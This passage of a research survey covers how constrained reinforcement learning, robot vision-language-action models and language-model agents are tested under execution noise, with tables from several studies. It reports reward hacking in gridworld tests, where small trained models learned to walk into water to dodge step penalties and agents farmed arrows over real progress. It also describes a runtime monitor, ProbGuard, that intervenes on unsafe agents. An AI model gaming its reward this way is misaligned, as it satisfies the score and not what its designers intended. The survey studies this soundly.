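PPO-Lagrangian and CUP are standard constrained algorithms. CPPO gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and RAMU allows for errors in the transition model. On Track, CUP was the safest of the four under both disturbances. On Stab, CUP was the safest under observation noise, but CPPO was clearly safer under the action disturbance. The results varied too much to rank the other three under the action disturbance. A designer who tested Stab only with observation noise would therefore have chosen CUP, even if the machine would face action disturbances, under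 which CPPO was safer.

Wan and colleagues' Fuz-RL adds noise of several strengths to the state, estimates the value at each strength, and combines the estimates using learned weights that favour the worse ones. An existing constrained algorithm then trains on the combined estimates. In Fuz-CUP, that algorithm is CUP. In the table, Fuz-CUP is at least as safe as CUP in every column, with the largest improvement under the action disturbance on Stab. The three versions of Fuz-RL had a higher return than RAMU in 30 of 36 comparisons but a lower risk in only 19, so return alone would overstate their advantage.

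The action and observation disturbances in the quadrotor tests differ in both form and size, which may explain why disturbed actions appear more dangerous than disturbed observations. The observation noise is a new Gaussian error at every step. The action disturbance is a constant force that begins at step 20, lasts 80 steps and then fades by 10% per step, so it resembles a temporary fault more than a series of independent slips. On a pole-balancing task, PPO-Lagrangian's risk was lower under the action disturbance (0.27) than under observation noise (0.40).

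Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained versions of SAC to fly a quadrotor along a three-dimensional path. They tested every trained policy with no disturbance and under several disturbances, and reported the share of episodes in which the quadrotor dropped below its minimum height.

| Method | No disturbance | Commands one step late | Constant error in commands | Quadrotor 5% heavier | Downward force of 3% of its weight |
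|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2% | 0% | 5% | 100% | 69% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73% | 16% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SAC with a safety filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without disturbances, plain SAC looks almost as safe as the other methods, but a small constant force makes it fail in more than two thirds of episodes. Under the downward force, SAC-Lagrangian is safer than SAC with a penalty, but it is less safe when the quadrotor is heavier. Extra weight is so harmful because the motors can change their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and 5% more mass uses up half of that. Kushwaha and Biron replaced the filter's learned model with a physical one that predicts much more accurately, but the heavier quadrotor still failed in every episode.

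Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in published benchmarks and in their own grid-world experiments, where no algorithm was best under every kind of change. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes tested and cover only those.

### What current safety benchmarks include

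Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of safety tasks, is deterministic and has no built-in way to add disturbances, so researchers add their own, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* did with its 5% action noise. In four navigation tasks, that paper's constrained agent had an average cost of 0.0 over the last ten test episodes, compared with 38 to 207 for PPO without constraints. (Every time step with a violation adds 1 to the cost.)

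Both agents were trained and tested with noise, so these results belong in the bottom right cell of the two-by-two table. They show that the constraint worked under this noise, but not whether the noise made either agent safer or how the agents would behave without noise.

Wan and colleagues, and Kushwaha and Biron, tested their quadrotors in Safe-Control-Gym, a collection that includes disturbances to observations, actions and the machine's physical properties. A benchmark's settings can also distort a violation rate. Kushwaha and Biron found that the software silently replaced their chosen starting positions with its defaults. About a third of two-dimensional episodes and two thirds of three-dimensional ones then began with the quadrotor already tilted beyond its limit, a violation no controller could avoid. In three dimensions, following the default path accurately also meant breaking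 the speed limit on 41% of time steps. Kushwaha and Biron corrected both problems before running their tests.

Robust-Gymnasium, a collection of tasks by Gu and colleagues, offers the most choice. A tester can add Gaussian or uniform noise to the actions or let an adversary change them, and can do either at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. Nine of the tasks have safety constraints such as speed limits. Because testers can choose different settings, two papers can both use Robust-Gymnasium and report violation rates that readers can't compare.

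### How many test episodes are enough?

If a policy fails in a share r of episodes, it gets through n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that n clean episodes still allow at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 0.05:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Test episodes, with no failures | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
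|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The ten clean episodes in the risk-averse study's navigation tasks therefore still allow a violation in about a quarter of episodes. (The interval in the section on shields gave 3.6% rather than 3.0% after 100 clean trials because it was two-sided.)

A test can also allow a few failures. Kushwaha and Biron conclude with 95% confidence that a controller's failure rate is below 5% if it fails at most once in 100 episodes, 4 times in 200 or 8 times in 300. A longer test is less likely to reject a good controller. A controller that fails in 2% of episodes would pass the 100-episode test about 40% of the time and the 300-episode test about 85% of the time. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks good would let too many unsafe controllers pass.

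Kushwaha and Biron's procedure certified 68 of 80 policies with safety filters. In 200 further episodes per policy, none of the 68 failed more than 4.0% of the time. The bound requires no assumptions about the filter's model, but it applies only to one fixed controller in the conditions of the test. For example, the corridor's edge policy would pass any number of episodes without slips. Pooling episodes from several training runs also weakens the conclusion. With ten runs of ten episodes each, a designer can estimate how safe an algorithm's policies are on average, but has only ten episodes from the policy that will be deployed.

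A tester can compare two policies in fewer episodes by giving both the same starting positions and disturbances. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) does this for robot policies, fixing every starting state and disturbance before the tests begin. In the corridor, any sequence of slips that makes the agent on the outer row fall would also make the agent on the edge fall, so the edge can never look safer by chance in a paired test.

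### Searching for failures

Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare. With a slip probability of 0.01, the agent on the outer row falls in about 0.1% of episodes. If the tester raises the slip probability to 0.5, the agent falls in about 98% of episodes, and the tester quickly sees how it fails.

To estimate the real failure rate from such a search, the tester has to weight each run by its probability under the real noise divided by its probability in the search, instead of just counting failures. A slip has probability 0.01 under the real noise and 0.5 in the search, so each slip multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each move without a slip multiplies it by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

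*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a more directed search. In one of its tasks, a truck must not drive past the end of a line, and its commands to speed up or slow down may fail. The program simulates the policy and follows the possible outcomes that seem closest to an unsafe state. In most of the tasks with random outcomes, this found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes uniformly at random. In a block-stacking task, no version of the search found any, though that doesn't prove the policy safe.

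After finding an unsafe run, Jain and colleagues ask whether the policy could have avoided the failure. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever happens. A fault is a decision that could take the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. If a car hits a wall after accelerating towards it, the fault may lie several moves before the crash. If an object falls onto the car and no action could have avoided it, there is no fault. Their program works backwards through the run and checks each state for a safe alternative. It identified at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. Unlike a violation rate, this gives the designer a specific decision to correct.

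The definition ignores how likely each outcome is. In the corridor, two random slips in a row are always possible, so no policy is safe in this sense and no decision counts as a fault, not even walking along the edge. A tester could instead measure how much a decision raises the lowest achievable risk, the quantity β from the section on shields. With a slip probability of 0.05, this risk is 2.6% at the start. One forward move along the edge raises it to about 7.2%, even if the agent moves to the outer row immediately afterwards. The forward move is therefore a mistake by this measure, whether or not the agent falls.

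### What a report should state

A violation rate measured under noise is hard to interpret without the type and size of the noise. The size should be stated relative to the largest possible command, because a reader can't judge an error of 0.1 without knowing whether commands go up to 1 or 100.

The report should also say how the noise is correlated over time. Consider the controller from the section on optimal policies that halves its error at every step and must keep it within 0.5. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 causes violations on about 0.0015% of time steps. If the program instead draws one noise value from the same distribution and keeps it for the whole episode, the controller's error settles at twice that value. The long-run violation rate is then about 1.2%, roughly 800 times as high.

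Testing at several noise levels is more informative than testing at one, which may be too mild or too harsh to show differences between the controllers. With the heavier quadrotor, three of Kushwaha and Biron's four methods failed in every episode. A smaller increase in weight might have shown differences among those three. The noise levels should include zero, so that readers can see how much of the violation rate comes from the noise.

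Readers also need to know whether the learner trained on commanded or executed actions, since this can determine which route the learner takes. During the test, the evaluator should log both kinds of action. If the constraint is a limit on torque, noise can push a permitted command over the limit, so the violation rate depends on which action the evaluator checks. The two logs also help the evaluator tell whether the policy or the noise caused a failure.

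Many learned policies output a probability distribution over actions, and an evaluator can either sample from it or take the most likely action. Suppose a policy on the edge row steps towards the cliff with probability 1% and otherwise moves forward. It never falls if the evaluator always takes the most likely action, but falls in 9.6% of episodes if the evaluator samples. The test should use whichever method the deployed machine will use.

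A violation rate should be reported with its unit and a list of the constraints it covers. In Kushwaha and Biron's undisturbed path-following test, the quadrotor with the safety filter never broke the height limit that the filter protected, but it broke some other limit, such as one on its speed or angle, on 12.6% of time steps. SAC-Lagrangian, which had learned from all the constraints, broke none of them.

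Finally, evaluations should report the return alongside the violation rate, because a machine can avoid violations by doing very little. In the risk-averse study's Button task, the constrained agent reduced the average cost from about 151 to zero, but its reward also fell from 24.3 to 2.6. In the Push task, the cost fell from about 38 to zero while the reward rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

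## Do language-model and robot foundation-model agents cope with unreliable execution?

In the tests published so far, these agents mostly do not cope with unreliable execution. One leading robot model completed 96% of its simulated tasks when its commands took effect exactly, but only 23% when every command was off by a small constant amount. It is much less clear whether such agents are safe under execution noise, because most of these tests measure only task completion.

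In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of the situation and writes the next action as text. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Both learn most of their behaviour from pretraining on large collections of text, images or recorded robot movements, so they usually haven't been trained with the noise of the particular machine they control. But a designer can describe the noise to them in words, which is impossible with the controllers in the earlier sections. VLA models often output several actions at once, which the robot carries out before the model receives new images.

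### Acting without looking

Suppose the agent on the corridor's outer row sends ten "forward" commands in one block. If it looked after every move, it would step back after a slip, and only two slips in a row would make it fall. In a block it can't step back, so any two slips are enough:

chance of a fall = 1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9.

| Slip probability p | Looks after every move: episodes with a fall | Sends ten moves in one block: blocks with a fall |
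|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.43% |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 26.4% |

(The last column is slightly too kind to the block, because an agent that slips once ends up on the edge row, one cell short of the goal.)

A block of ten moves contains 45 pairs that could both slip, and a block of fifty contains 1,225. At p = 0.01, the agent falls 8.9% of the time when it makes fifty moves in one block, compared with 0.5% when it observes the result of each move before making the next. The margin still helps, but much of its value depends on the agent being able to recover after a slip.

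Errors in continuous movements also add up, and constant errors add up faster than random ones, as in the earlier comparison with an adversary. If a robot makes fifty movements in one block with a constant error of 1 mm each, its hand ends up 50 mm off. If the robot looked after every movement and corrected the error it saw, its hand would stay within about 1 mm of its intended position.

### A robot arm with inaccurate commands

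*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several VLA models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It disturbed the commands in five ways and also fine-tuned the best model, π0, to withstand disturbances. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Disturbance | π0 | π0 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Uniform noise, up to 0.04 either way | 63.5% | 69.8% |
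| Gaussian noise | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Constant error of 0.03 | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Each part of a command has a 5% chance of jumping to an extreme value | 52.7% | 58.7% |
| Each part of a command has a 5% chance of a spike of size 1 | 51.7% | 59.7% |

Commands appear to range from −1 to 1, since Guo and colleagues describe an error of 0.05 as 2.5% of the range. The constant error was smaller than the largest uniform error but did far more damage. If commands are small movements that add up, 25 constant errors of 0.03 total 0.75, while 25 random errors of up to 0.04 typically total about 0.12.

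The appendix gives the Gaussian noise a standard deviation of 0.3, but this may be a misprint, because π0 failed completely in another test at a noise level of only 0.1.

Guo and colleagues conclude that vision-language-action (VLA) models are less robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed images or instructions. They set the disturbances to the same percentage of each range, which isn't quite a fair comparison because a pixel error disappears with the next image, while a movement error leaves the arm in the wrong place.

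Their explanation is that behaviour cloning has a familiar weakness, since a model trained on fixed recordings gets few examples of recovering from mistakes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tests how VLA models respond to changes in their inputs and surroundings, is consistent with this explanation. Changes to the robot's starting position were among the most harmful, and an arm that noise has pushed off course is also in an unfamiliar position.

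### What noise-aware fine-tuning changed

π0 generates an action block by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step towards a plausible action. Its training loss measures how far these steps are from the ones that would lead to the recorded action. For the fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues looked for the error of up to 0.03 that increased this loss most, then trained the model on both the original and the disturbed actions. They disturbed the images and instructions too.

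Across the five kinds of action noise, average success rose from 44.5% to 53.3%, and success without noise fell almost not at all. Disturbing only the actions during training gave 52.8%, and disturbing only the inputs gave 48.5%. Disturbing the inputs may help with action noise because it prepares the model for unfamiliar scenes.

The gain is real but modest. The model was trained on recordings rather than in a simulator, so the data didn't show where a disturbed action led, and the model couldn't practise recovering from it. This differs greatly from the noise-injected training in the earlier section and may explain why the model still failed nearly half the time.

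The improvement was larger on a physical arm. After fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations per task, every method completed every task when nothing was disturbed. Guo and colleagues then disturbed the motor calibration and the communication with the arm, and separately the images, the instructions and the surroundings. Their method's success rate, pooled over all these disturbances, was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. More demonstrations also helped the ordinary model, whose success rate on one task rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65% with 100. The noise-aware model's success rate on that task rose from 92.5% to 95%.

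Under action noise, the ordinary models' gripper often missed the bowl and occasionally knocked it over. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. Guo and colleagues didn't report collisions, contact forces or distance from obstacles, so their tests measure neither safety nor caution. They also left external pushes, one of the more dangerous disturbances, out of the physical tests because pushing the arm could damage it.

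A different method with the same name does let the model practise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, continue a VLA model's training by reinforcement learning while noise disturbs its observations and actions. They prove that, under Gaussian actuator noise, the return falls short of an expert's by at most an amount of order

H L_r L_f^H × (initial error + total change in the policy during training + σ√d).

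H is the number of steps, d is the number of components in an action, L_r limits how fast the reward can change, and L_f limits how much a small difference can grow in one step. If differences can grow by 2% per step, L_f^H is about 7 after 100 steps and 52 after 200. If differences shrink at each step, L_f^H gets smaller as H increases.

To keep the second term small, the method penalizes large changes in the model's actions from one update to the next. The noise term, σ√d, stays the same however long training lasts. Zhang and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods, but their reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A robot that knocks over a glass but completes the task still gets the full reward, so this reward encourages a safety margin only if accidents also stop the robot from finishing.

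### Whisky without the effects

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran four language models on a text version of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, including the whisky test. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but no rules. Each model played 100 episodes per task.

| Model | Average return in the whisky test |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.8 |
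| GPT-5-mini | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 44.2 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the task as nearly solved and put the best possible score at about 45. But walking around the flask takes six steps, so an agent that doesn't drink can earn at most 50 − 6 = 44. GPT-5-mini's average of 47.9 is therefore a sign that it was drinking, not avoiding the flask.

If the whisky has no effect, an agent that drinks it and walks straight on to the gold earns 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. In that case, GPT-5-mini must have drunk the whisky in at least 55% of episodes to average 47.9. If the whisky had made 90% of the agent's later moves random, reaching the gold would have taken more than twenty further steps on average, and an agent that drank would have averaged well below 44.

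The likely explanation is in the published code. After the drink, the program by Leike and colleagues replaces moves at random only when the player is human. For other agents, the programmer has to add the randomness to how the agent chooses actions. The scores suggest that Çağatan and Zhao did not do this, so the whisky gave 5 points with no drawback. The result therefore can't show whether language models avoid states that make their actions unreliable. Drinking the whisky wasn't reckless either, since the prompt didn't mention its effect.

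None of the other tasks makes ordinary moves slip, but failures still occur. In one task, GPT-5-mini had to walk around lava. In a failed episode, it wrote that it was below a safe gap when it was still below the lava, and it moved up into the lava. The command took effect exactly as issued, so the mistake was in the decision.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on an island surrounded by water. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They seem to have treated it as the goal, and drowning early avoided the penalty of 1 for each further step. This is the same scoring problem as in the corridor, where an early fall can lose fewer points than a long walk.

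### A grid game with slips

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) did include slips. In its game, an agent must collect three keys and leave through a door while seeing only the 5 × 5 cells around it. The game combines many difficulties, only some of which concern execution.

| What is unreliable | What happens in the game |
|---|---|
| Execution | Moves fail with a probability between 0% and 10%; low energy, changes in the weather and a later change in the agent can make failures more frequent |
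| Sensing | Up to 20% of visible cells may be misread; some cells stay hidden until the agent pays to reveal them |
| The world itself | Hazards spread, and the agent is sometimes moved to another place |

With everything switched on, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 34% to 50% of episodes on a 6 × 6 grid and in 26% to 38% on a 10 × 10 grid. The fifth model, Qwen3, succeeded in 2% and 0%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes. For the first four models the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so most of the differences among them could be chance.

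We can't tell how much of the failure came from slips, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied four other difficulties one at a time (misread cells, hidden cells, spreading hazards and forced relocation) but did not do the same for slips. Those tests used only five episodes per setting, so one episode changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

The slips are also mild. A failed move seems to leave the agent where it was instead of pushing it into a neighbouring cell. If so, slips waste time but don't make walking beside a hazard more dangerous, and an agent has little reason to keep a wider margin. The game has a score that falls when the agent touches a hazard, but the published averages include only successful episodes, so an agent that ran into hazards and never reached the door would not lower its average. We can therefore learn little from these results about caution or safety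 under execution noise.

### Does it help to warn the agent?

In principle, a warning could spare a language model thousands of falls in training. A model that reads "one move in twenty slips towards the cliff" has the information it needs to choose the outer row on its first attempt.

Neither grid study compared agents with and without a warning about slips, and there appears to be no direct comparison in published work. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka told every model in the prompt that observations might be wrong, that the world might change and that it should act robustly. They didn't mention slips in the prompt, but they gave the models a log of recent events that included each slip after it happened. A model could have learned from the log that moves sometimes failed, but the experiment doesn't show whether any did.

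The closest evidence is about goals rather than noise. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, an agent earns reward for driving over arrows, and a hidden score measures its progress around the track. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told.

The corridor would make a good test of warnings because the better route depends on the slip probability. With a fall penalty of 100 steps, the outer row is better at a slip probability of 5%, but the edge is better at 0.05%. A model that takes the outer row in both cases is reacting to the word "slip" rather than the size of the risk. A third group without a warning would show whether the model can work out the risk from its own slips.

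### The agent's own randomness

Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same agent can issue different commands in the same situation. The designer can remove this randomness, as with other learned policies, by always taking the most probable command, but execution noise, such as wheel slip, would remain.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to catch dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. The monitor sorts situations into a small number of states, such as "stove on, agent outside the kitchen", and estimates from past runs how often one state leads to another. It uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance is too low.

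For household agents, prompting the model again at such moments reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further. These tests do measure safety. Prompting again reduced unsafe behaviour by much more than it reduced task completion, so the agents were safer not only because they did less.

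The monitor's probabilities combine the model's random choices with everything that happens after a command. The monitor can predict danger under familiar conditions without separating the two. But if the wheels become more slippery after the recorded runs, it will underestimate the danger until it has learned from new runs.
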